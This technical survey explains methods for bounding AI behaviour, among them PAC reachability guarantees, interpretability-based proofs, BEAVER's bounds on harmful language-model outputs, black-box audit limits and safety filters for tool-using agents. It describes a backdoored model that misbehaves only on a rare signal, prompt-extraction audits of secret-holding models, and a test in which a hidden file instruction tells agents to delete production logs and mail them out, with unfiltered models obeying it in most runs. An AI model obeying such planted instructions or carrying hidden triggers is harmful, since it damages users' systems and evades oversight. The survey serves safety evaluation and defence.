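In another example, similar to the tank, the inflow is 10, and the outflow f(A) increases with the amount A and lies between 2A and 5A, so the amount must settle between 2 and 5. Suppose the readings at one moment put the amount between 1.9 and 2.1 and the outflow between 5 and 7. Since f increases, the outflow can't exceed 7 for amounts below 1.9 or be less than 5 for amounts above 2.1. The readings therefore narrow the envelope only by lowering its upper limit to 7 for amounts between 1.4 and 1.9 and raising its lower limit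 to 5 for amounts between 2.1 and 2.5.

Kay and colleagues found the same local effect with data generated from f(A) = 3A. They then specified that f doesn't get steeper as the amount grows, and set limits on the tank's capacity. With the same data, the predicted upper limit on the amount fell from 5 to 3.6, close to the true resting level of 3.3. Because f couldn't get steeper, each reading also constrained amounts far from the one observed.

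This caution is useful for a learned agent because, as Kay and colleagues point out, a system in continuous operation often shows only a small part of its range. A cleaning robot may never visit one end of the corridor in a year of moves, and SQUID would leave the envelope there as wide as it was. However, the narrowed envelope is not strictly sound. SQUID assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of known width, and because a bell curve sets no absolute limit on the noise, there is a small chance that SQUID deletes the true equation.

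A policy that changes during the record causes a different failure. If the readings from before and after the change contradict each other, SQUID rejects the model and the engineer learns that something is wrong. If they are compatible, SQUID narrows the envelope around a policy the agent no longer follows. Kuipers describes a monitoring system, MIMIC, that reduces this danger by tracking several models at once, including models of possible faults, before the data have refuted the normal one. He cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a case in which operators held on to one explanation for too long.

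### What "probably approximately correct" promises

When nobody can justify an envelope but the agent is easy to run, an engineer can run the system many times, record where each run ends, and draw a region R around the results. R is an estimate of the reachable set, and the question is how often a new run will end outside it.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare three methods that answer this with the same kind of guarantee. Let V(R) be the probability that a new run ends outside R. The guarantee is

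P(V(R) > ε) ≤ β.

The region is "approximately" correct because a share of runs, at most ε, may escape it. The guarantee is only "probable" because the sample may have been unrepresentative, and the chance of that is at most β. Both ε and β are above zero, so the guarantee never shows that an accident is impossible.

In the hold-out method, the engineer draws the region first and then tests it on M fresh runs. If none escapes, the largest believable value of V(R) is the one for which M successes in a row would still have had probability β:

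ε = 1 − β^(1/M).

With β at one in a billion, ε is 1.4% for 1,500 runs and 0.14% for 15,000. If some runs escape, a similar formula based on the number of escapes gives a larger ε. Dietrich and colleagues tested regions drawn for a chaotic oscillator, and the bounds averaged 2.26% with 1,500 runs and 0.73% with 15,000.

Conformal prediction adjusts the region rather than only evaluating it. The engineer chooses an error rate in advance, scores each new run by how far inside or outside the region it lands, and moves the boundary until the right share of runs is inside. The standard guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and a guarantee for the particular sample drawn requires more data. Choosing the error rate after counting the runs that fall outside would invalidate the guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues show how to correct for this, but the corrected bounds are looser (2.80%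 and 0.84% in the same tests).

Scenario optimisation looks for the smallest region of a given shape that contains all the sampled runs. It may then discard a few runs that force the region to be large, and a formula gives how many it can discard without exceeding ε and β. With 72,347 runs, this method and conformal prediction produced nearly identical regions, but with 1,047 runs, conformal prediction changed the region's volume much more. Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the other two methods for guarantees of this kind.

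All three methods assume that past and future runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Retraining the policy or changing the situations it meets breaks this assumption. The old value of ε then no longer applies, even as a rough guide, because the new policy may go to places the old one never visited. However, if no outcome becomes more than twice as likely as before, at most a fraction 2ε of the new runs fall outside the prediction. Showing that a retrained network meets this condition requires knowledge of both policies, which the samples don't provide.

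The assumption can also fail when nobody has changed anything. If the engineer resets the corridor robot's visit counter before every short test, no test will include the fatal thousandth visit to cell 3, but the counter keeps running when the robot is in use. The assumption also fails when a person chooses the starting situations, because anyone who finds the 2% of cases that escape can cause one every time.

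### Proofs built from an explanation

Understanding how a network works can support a stronger kind of guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few whole numbers. They used explanations of how the networks work to prove a lower limit on the share of inputs that each network answers correctly.

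A simplified network that receives four numbers from 1 to 64 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but a network that reads a page of text has far too many possible inputs for this approach.

Now suppose somebody works out the mechanism. The network gives each number a score that is higher for larger numbers, converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and copies the number with the most attention. The share of a number with score s is proportional to eˢ. If consecutive numbers have scores 3 apart, each of the smaller numbers gets at most e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 times as much attention as the largest. The largest number's share is therefore at least 1/(1 + 3 × 0.05), or about 87%, and the network is always right.

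Real weights don't follow the rule exactly. Suppose each score can differ from the rule's value by up to 1.5. In the worst case, two consecutive numbers then have equal scores, and the argument no longer shows that the larger one wins. The shortest fix is to guarantee nothing for inputs that contain the number just below their largest. The argument still works for all other inputs, because scores at least 6 apart remain at least 3 apart after the errors. This proof guarantees 94% accuracy. A slightly longer proof uses the 63 actual gaps between neighbouring scores. If each gap is greater than ln 3 ≈ 1.1, the largest number always gets more than half of the attention, and the guarantee rises to 100%.

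Gross and colleagues measured this trade-off between proof length and tightness of the bound with 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs appeared to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. A short proof has to assume that these leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. When several matrices are multiplied together, the errors compound until the bound is vacuous.

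Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that was about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Other researchers' earlier explanations gave only vacuous bounds. Trying to write a proof therefore also tests whether an explanation is as complete as it seems.

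A false explanation does less damage here than a false Lipschitz constant. The explanation is used only to choose which calculations to do, and the calculations in the proof use the actual weights. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy is low, but the guarantee still holds. The analyst can therefore use an explanation from an untrusted source, as long as somebody checks the proof.

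### Estimates that compete with sampling

The leftover errors in a large network usually cancel to some extent, but a worst-case proof can't rely on that. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, tries to calculate how often a network will do something instead of seeking such a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. Its average output over all inputs is the probability of catastrophe.

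Rare events make this average hard to measure by running the network. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An engineer would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it, because its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. An engineer who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

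ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that knowledge of structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation of roughly the same length, and runs no longer than 1/δ² runs of the network would take. Let M(c, x) be the network's output for a context c and a random input x, and let G(c) be the estimate of its average over x. The principle requires

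average over c of [G(c) − E M(c, x)]² ≤ δ² × average over c of Var M(c, x),

where E and Var are the mean and variance over x. The right-hand side is the error to expect from averaging 1/δ² samples. The context prevents cheating, since with a single question to answer, the explanation could just contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has not defined this word formally, but it roughly means that the estimator must not assume inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose its explanation suggests an average output of 0 for a network with n-bit inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0. If the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until somebody supplies a better explanation, so these results are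 estimates and not sound bounds.

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods for several problems with random ingredients, a proof sketch for random networks, and partial progress on networks with one trained layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) completed the work on random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For inputs drawn at random from a bell curve, their method calculates summaries of each layer's activity, called cumulants, from those of the layer before. The first cumulants are the mean of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units.

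The absolute-value network shows why means are not enough. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Adding the means gives 0.80, which is correct. Adding the variances gives 0.68, almost twice the true value of 0.36, because this ignores that one unit is always off when the other is on. Their covariance is −0.16, and adding it twice to 0.68 gives the true variance.

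In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, they were less efficient than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near two in a million to within 30%, although a sample of that size would usually contain no such event.

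The theorem behind these results limits only the average error over randomly drawn weights, so the error for a particular network can still be large. Trained weights are also not drawn at random, because training selects them for the behaviour they produce. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem and expect a solution to need a record of the training.

Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), gives a cryptographic reason for this. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If somebody scrambled a network's weights in this way, efficiently analysing them would reveal no more than observing the network's inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to identify each piece of structure as training creates it. Winer concedes that ARC does not yet have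 a single non-trivial problem of this type that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is more pessimistic in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), which predates the principle. He argues that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". He also describes a model that misbehaves only when it receives a very rare signal, for example the factors of a number that nobody can yet factorise. The estimated probability of catastrophe would be negligible, and perhaps accurate, but the model would still be dangerous if the signal appeared. A sound bound would have to include that behaviour, however improbable.

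### How much of a network anyone can explain

A complete explanation of the largest models is a long way off. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

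Lindsey also expects records of behaviour to become less informative. Newer Claude models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a log of what a model wrote contains less of what led to its actions. The team is developing tools that read the model's internal activity. These can help investigators find out why a model misbehaved, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A reading of the activity on one input also doesn't limit what the model does on another.

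Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is much more hopeful. He argues that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the evidence for their long-held belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. In an improved version of the image network that contained that neuron, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

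Other researchers disputed the wider claim. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two sides may be measuring different kinds of understanding, since identifying what a neuron mainly responds to is easier than explaining everything it does. A short proof about the whole network requires the full explanation, because small unexplained contributions from thousands of neurons can add up to a different action.

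## Bounding the probability of what a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the probabilities favour high-scoring tokens. The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Sorting behaviours into possible and impossible ones, which worked for the tank and the vehicle, is useless for text drawn this way.

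### Every text is possible

A power of e is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next unless the computer rounds its probability to zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. The set of possible texts therefore contains every text up to the length limit, including every insult and every password. "The model may write anything" is a vacuous bound, but it includes no spurious behaviour, so neither better calculation nor complete knowledge of the weights can tighten it.

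Many systems truncate the choice of next token, for example by sampling only from the k most probable tokens or from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which leaves one possible answer per prompt. Truncation makes some texts impossible, but allowing 20 tokens at each step still leaves about 4 × 10⁴¹ possible answers of 32 tokens. Anyone who has the weights can also turn truncation off.

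It is more useful to ask how probable the bad texts are. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, all four refused every request, so a tester who saw only those answers would have rated the models equally safe. When the researchers explored other likely answers to the same requests, they measured a harm probability of 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for Mistral-7B.

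### Searching the tree of answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes sound bounds on such a probability. The program needs a prompt, a model whose next-token probabilities it can read, and a judge, any program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

BEAVER arranges the answers in a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching a point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The ends of the explored branches form the frontier. Each end is either a complete answer that the judge has accepted or rejected, or an unresolved branch. The program repeats four steps.

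1. Select the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
2. If the answer is incomplete, run the network once and replace the branch with all its one-token extensions.
3. If the answer is complete, ask the judge for a verdict.
4. Update the limits, and stop if every unresolved branch has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance chosen in advance, or if the budget has run out.

Suppose the accepted answers have a total probability of 0.6, the rejected ones 0.3 and the unresolved branches 0.1. The unresolved branches might lead only to acceptable answers or only to violations, so the probability of a violation lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

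The true probability lies between these limits after every step. An unresolved branch works like an abstract state that stands for all its continuations. Extending it divides its probability among the extensions, so the total and the limits stay the same. Accepting or rejecting a branch removes its probability from the unresolved total, which can only bring the limits closer together.

In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the judge rejects any answer containing `rm`, which deletes files, or two other risky strings. With ε = 0.08, BEAVER runs the network eight times. It finds three acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one violation with a probability of 0.09, so the probability of a violation is between 0.09 and 0.42. No later token can make an answer containing `rm` acceptable, so the judge can reject an unfinished answer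 as soon as `rm` appears. Rejecting early for both `rm` and `chmod`, which changes file permissions, raises the lower limit to 0.17 and requires three fewer runs of the network.

Always expanding the most probable incomplete answer reaches a given tolerance with the fewest expansions. An extension is never more probable than the answer it extends, and any method of this kind must expand every incomplete answer with a probability above ε. BEAVER expands only those. To save memory, it also discards improbable tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain sound.

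### What BEAVER has certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, a violation was an answer containing one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company. In the second, the models completed computer code, and the researchers used pattern-matching rules to look for known kinds of insecure code. In the third, the models finished provocative sentences, and the Detoxify classifier scored the answers for toxicity. Answers were at most 16 tokens long for the first task and 32 for the others.

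Each task had 300 prompts, with added instructions that pushed the model towards a violation. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a violation exceeds 10%, and as safe otherwise. If BEAVER's limits on that probability fall on both sides of 10%, the prompt is left undecided. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left undecided.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
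|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The researchers compared BEAVER with a sound sampling method, which draws complete answers and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts risky for toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many for insecure code. For email addresses, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, although sampling needed 13 times as many runs of the network.

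Part of the gap behind the 7.6 figure probably comes from how the two methods count violations. When BEAVER's judge rejects the beginning of an answer, BEAVER counts all its continuations as violations, whereas the sampling method counts only the one answer it has drawn. Many of the toxic prompts are also easy to recognise without a proof. For Gemma-3-12B, the proved probability of a toxic answer averaged at least 68%, so a tester who drew a few dozen answers and counted the toxic ones could be confident that most of these prompts were risky.

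Proving a prompt safe is harder than proving it risky, because BEAVER must find acceptable answers with a total probability of at least 90% to certify safety, but violations totalling just over 10% to certify a risk. Across the five models, it certified only 14% of the code prompts safe and left 46% undecided. Lowering the tolerance ε helps, but each tenfold reduction takes five to seven times as many runs. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of prompts certified safe from 24 to 93, but increased the average number of runs per prompt from 219 to about 6,100. The upper and lower limits were still 15 percentage points apart on average. Certifying that a violation has less than a one-in-a-million chance would require closing almost all of that gap.

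Truncation makes the task much easier. With a fairly typical setting (a temperature of 0.7 and at most 20 tokens to choose from), only 9 of the 300 code prompts remained unresolved. With greedy decoding, none did. These certificates hold only while the system uses the same setting.

### A bound that can prove only harm

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tree to look for much rarer harms. If a program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, the sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a sound lower bound.

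Their program decides where to search by combining the probability of each branch with a signal from the model's internal activity that tends to accompany harmful text. A misleading signal can misdirect the search and leave the bound lower than necessary, but it can't make the bound false. Similarly, a wrong explanation of a network can weaken the bound that a compact proof gives on the network's accuracy, but can't make that bound false.

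In tests with a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero. The guided search usually found some, and its positive lower bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The true probability may be far higher than these bounds. In the test with the smallest positive bound, the upper limit from sampling was 26%, so the two methods together only placed the probability between about 10⁻³⁴ and 26%.

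More searching can raise the lower bound but never gives an upper bound, so this method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. In the November 2026 revision of *BEAVER*, Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two approaches using two models and 50 prompts from each of two tasks, for 200 cases in total. Their own implementation of the guided search certified 51 cases as risky and none as safe, while BEAVER certified 92 as risky and 43 as safe. However, the comparison used the 10% threshold, and the guided search was designed for much rarer events.

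### Longer answers and imperfect judges

BEAVER's answers were at most 32 tokens long, about the length of a sentence. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb had earlier made text generation small enough to check by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, so their results hold for the truncated process (*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, 2025). Kapoor and colleagues use the same truncation but send the discarded probability to a state labelled "unknown" to account for the rest of the original process.

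If the analysis keeps at least a share α of the probability at every step, it retains at least αᴸ after L tokens. With α = 0.99, this lower bound is 72% after 32 tokens but only 0.7% after 500. To guarantee 90% after 500 tokens, the analysis must keep 99.98% at every step, which usually means following many more branches. Real losses can be smaller than this worst case, but the number of plausible continuations still grows quickly with length.

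Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains at random and applied BEAVER only to the answer after each chain. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 of the sampled chains contained draft code that passed the security check, but BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 80 of these cases. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the dangerous line, which appeared only in the answer, so reading the chain alone would have missed the problem.

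All these bounds also depend on the classifier used to judge the text. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised Detoxify's cut-off for toxicity from 0.4 to 0.8 in an earlier set of tests, the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318. Each count is correct for its own cut-off. An insult that Detoxify wrongly scores below the cut-off counts as acceptable, and further searching won't reveal the mistake.

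Repeated runs of BEAVER with the same settings disagreed on three to six of 300 verdicts because the software that ran the model returned slightly different probabilities. Other people may therefore be unable to reproduce a certificate for a prompt close to the threshold.

### Covering every prompt

A BEAVER certificate covers one prompt, but users can type anything. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a collection of prompts by sampling from it. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in their email collection are risky for each of the five models. This bound doesn't cover prompts outside the collection, including new ones an attacker could write.

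Somebody who can only send prompts and read answers would have to try every possible prompt. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that for prompts of up to n tokens from a vocabulary Σ, the number of queries grows in proportion to |Σ|ⁿ in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of length ten.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, consider models that always answer the same prompt in the same way. They give a short proof that an auditor cannot establish that such a model is safe by trying all prompts but one. Another model could give the same answers to those prompts and misbehave on the last, and the auditor would declare it safe too, having seen the same evidence.

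An auditor can miss rare misbehaviour even when choosing queries cleverly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves on a share ε of all inputs, scattered at random. An auditor who makes m queries has a probability of at most mε of finding a bad input, even if they use earlier answers to choose each query. If one input in a million is bad, a thousand queries have at most a 0.1% chance of finding one.

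Feng and Stiller also measured how often partial audits miss leaks. They trained language models to memorize invented secrets but refuse to reveal them, then tried 4,096 prompts on each of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt extracted the secret. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would find no leak in about 41% of those 30. If only one prompt extracts the secret, the auditor needs to try 3,892 for a 95% chance of finding it. In one other combination, the secret leaked when the software processed prompts in groups of eight but not when it processed them one at a time, so the result of even a complete audit depends on how the software runs the model.

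Having the weights helps, but certifying a model of this deterministic kind for all prompts is still co-NP-complete, according to Feng and Stiller. The prompt that causes a leak is a short proof of it, but safe models don't all have short, quickly checkable proofs of safety unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For sampled text, it is hard even to decide whether the violation probability for a single prompt exceeds an exact threshold. BEAVER avoids this difficulty by leaving some prompts undecided.

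These results concern the worst case, and the problem is tractable for some restricted networks. Feng and Stiller describe one whose early layers combine only nearby tokens and whose last layer has a single attention head that reads the whole text. If the network chooses between two outputs, an efficient algorithm can check every prompt in a suitably described set. With two layers that read the whole text, the problem can become co-NP-complete again.

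### Replacing the network with a finite model

To reason about all texts without listing them, Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the network with a weighted automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states and, for each token t, a matrix M(t) of weights for moving between them. It gives the text w₁…wₙ the value

f(w₁…wₙ) = λ M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) μ,

where λ and μ contain the starting and final weights. Because many texts lead to the same combination of states, the automaton is a finite abstraction. If it matched a language model, an analyst could find the total probability of all texts containing a forbidden phrase, whatever their length, by calculating with matrices.

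To construct the automaton, Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite a transformer's attention as a recurrent calculation. Attention produces a weighted average of earlier tokens' values, which a program can compute by reading the tokens in order and updating the average's numerator and denominator. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, each up to a maximum length. Each entry is the network's output for the combined text. An automaton with r states can reproduce the table if the table's rank is r, but can only approximate it if the rank is higher.

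So far this is a theoretical proposal for one-layer transformers, with no implementation on a real transformer. The table also grows exponentially with the maximum length, which the automaton was meant to avoid. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, there are 2.5 billion beginnings and as many endings, so the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test of whether a model's texts follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. If the total difference between the two distributions is less than ε, the probability of any set of texts differs by less than ε/2. So if the automaton never produces a forbidden text, the model produces one with probability less than ε/2. However, the number of samples the test needs again grows exponentially with the length of the texts. The stated guarantee is also too strong. The test is supposed to accept every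 difference below ε and reject every difference above it, but no finite number of samples can distinguish differences that are arbitrarily close to ε on either side.

Finite models are already useful for controlling text. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of weighted automaton, to imitate a language model. For any rule that a finite-state machine can check, a program can calculate how likely the imitation is to satisfy the rule after each possible next token, and use these probabilities to steer the language model. Steering makes the output obey the rule, but it doesn't bound the probability of what the language model would write without steering.

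A filter can enforce a rule without any model of the network. As Feng and Stiller point out, if trusted software replaces every answer that the judge rejects with a fixed acceptable one, no rejected answer reaches the user, whatever the prompt. The probability of a violation, as the judge defines it, is then zero, even though the network still gives every text some probability. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

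## Risk bounds for tool-using agents that hold whichever model is in control

Trusted software can check what a language model does as well as what it writes. An agent acts on files or money through tool calls, structured requests such as "delete this file", and a program between the model and the tools can block a call. Checking each call separately is not enough, because a harmless call can make a later harmful one possible. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how to bound the probability of harm over a whole task, whichever model is behind such a filter.

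### Four facts in place of a transcript

In one example, an agent has to obtain confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. It can read, write, delete, send, and change permissions with chmod. A sixth action, HALT, hands the task to a person and ends the run. The agent does harm if it gives itself access to the protected directory before confirmation and then writes or deletes there. It also does harm if it deletes something elsewhere and then uses "send".

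A language model chooses each tool call after reading the transcript so far, and nobody can list all possible transcripts. Baheri and Wei therefore reduce the transcript to four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. Each of the 16 combinations of answers is an abstract state, and with six types of call there are 96 state-call pairs. This is predicate abstraction again, but here the analyst never calculates which call the network will choose.

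The filter, also called a shield, is a table of the calls it permits in each abstract state. HALT is always permitted. If the model proposes a forbidden call, the software can end the run or refuse the call and ask again. A controller is whatever chooses the calls, whether a language model, a script or an attacker. The guarantee covers every controller that works behind the filter, provided four assumptions hold.

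1. Once we know the abstract state and the call, the rest of the transcript tells us nothing more about what happens next. The controller may still use the whole transcript to choose the call.
2. Harm is permanent, so a run that becomes unsafe stays unsafe.
3. The agent can always stop, and stopping is safe unless harm has already happened.
4. The tools respond in the same way to the same call, whoever issued it.

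The fourth assumption lets an engineer replace the model without a new proof. A file system deletes a file in the same way whether a small or a large model makes the call. But the description of the call has to include every detail that matters, such as which directory the file is in.

### The worst controller and the worst odds

Suppose first that we know the probability P(s′ | s, a) that call a leads from state s to state s′. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls that any controller can cause from state s. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the run has halted. In any other state it is 0 when no calls are left, and otherwise

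Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The controller picks the permitted call with the worst prospects, on the assumption that it will do the same at every later step. As in the worst-case analysis of a vehicle, this covers every policy. A controller that remembers, plans or acts at random can't do more harm, because the first assumption makes the rest of the transcript irrelevant to what a call does.

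In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs. For each pair of a state and a call, which they call a row, the logs show how often each result followed. The true probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies, so the analysis allows every set of probabilities whose total difference from them is at most

r = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2) × R/δ)).

Here n is the number of observations of that row, m is the number of results the call can have, R is the number of rows, and δ is the permitted chance that the true probabilities lie outside the limits in any row. The upper bound Uₖ(s) then takes the worst case twice:

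Uₖ(s) = max over permitted a, and over allowed probabilities q, of Σ q(s′) × Uₖ₋₁(s′).

The inner maximum is easy to calculate. Moving probability from one result to another counts twice in the total difference, so the program can move at most r/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous one.

Suppose there are 10 rows, δ is 5%, and a call with two possible results, harmless and harmful, occurs 1,000 times in the logs. Then r = √(0.002 × ln 400) ≈ 0.109. If 2% of the observed calls caused harm, the true rate is at most about 0.02 + r/2 ≈ 0.075. The bound on the probability of at least one harmful result in two such calls is 1 − (1 − 0.075)² ≈ 0.14. For ten calls it is 0.54, although a true rate of 2% would give only 0.18. Halving r requires four times as many observations.

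The formula works for any number of results, but it is loose when harm is rare. Even if none of the 1,000 calls had caused harm, its upper bound on the rate of harm would be 5.5%. The hold-out formula, with the same chance of error per row, would give 0.5%.

In ordinary logs, the agent chose which calls to repeat, so the number of observations can depend on the results. For example, the agent may have stopped using a command after it went wrong. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each row before looking at the logs and use only the first n observations. If a row has fewer than n, they assume nothing about its probabilities, so any result listed as possible could have probability 1.

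With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all controllers and all filters at once, so a program can use the same logs to choose the filter. The program starts by permitting every call, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound is within a chosen limit. It gives priority to forbidding calls that add much risk and that the task seldom needs, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. The search always succeeds because it can fall back on a filter that permits only HALT, which has zero risk.

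*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced a filter that is safe for every set of probabilities consistent with the data. The filter is also optimal, since it admits every policy that is safe under all those probabilities, including policies that take a risky action only occasionally. According to Baheri and Wei, it requires a fixed number of samples of each pair from a simulator. Baheri and Wei's method can use a company's existing records, but it forbids calls outright and does not guarantee the least restrictive filter.

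### How the filter performed

Baheri and Wei first tested the bound on a problem where they could calculate the exact risk. An agent crosses a grid of 49 cells with an unsafe block of nine in the middle, and its moves slip 16% of the time. Without a filter, the worst controller enters the block almost surely within 16 moves. The program used 12,000 logged runs to build a filter with a certified risk bound of 0.072, below the budget of 0.10. The bound was about eight times the exact worst-case risk of 0.009. With 120,000 runs, the bound for the same filter fell to 0.023. In another test, the true risk never exceeded the bound in 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes.

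The grid filter forbade 50.5% of the available state-call pairs. It would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used all the data instead of discarding surplus observations.

For the file system, the logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never took either route to harm. A simpler method that treats the observed frequencies as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. A hostile controller then did harm every time. It made calls that the scripted agent had never made, so the logs contained no evidence about their effects.

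Baheri and Wei's method treats such calls as unknown and forbids them wherever a listed result could lead to harm. It forbade about four of the 96 pairs (4.2%). Another simple rule, which forbids every pair seen fewer than ten times, was also safe but forbade 80.2% of the pairs, most of them harmless.

The certified risk of the new filter was zero to two decimal places. With 4,000 observations per row, the formula adds at least 2% for any permitted call that could directly cause harm, so the filter evidently blocked every listed route to harm. Like the proof that the corridor robot never reaches the stairs, the guarantee therefore depends mainly on the list of possible results and only slightly on the observed frequencies.

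The researchers then put language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters behind the same filter and ran each at two temperatures. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The table shows five of the seven controllers.

| Controller | Unsafe runs, no filter | Unsafe runs, filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter |
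|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
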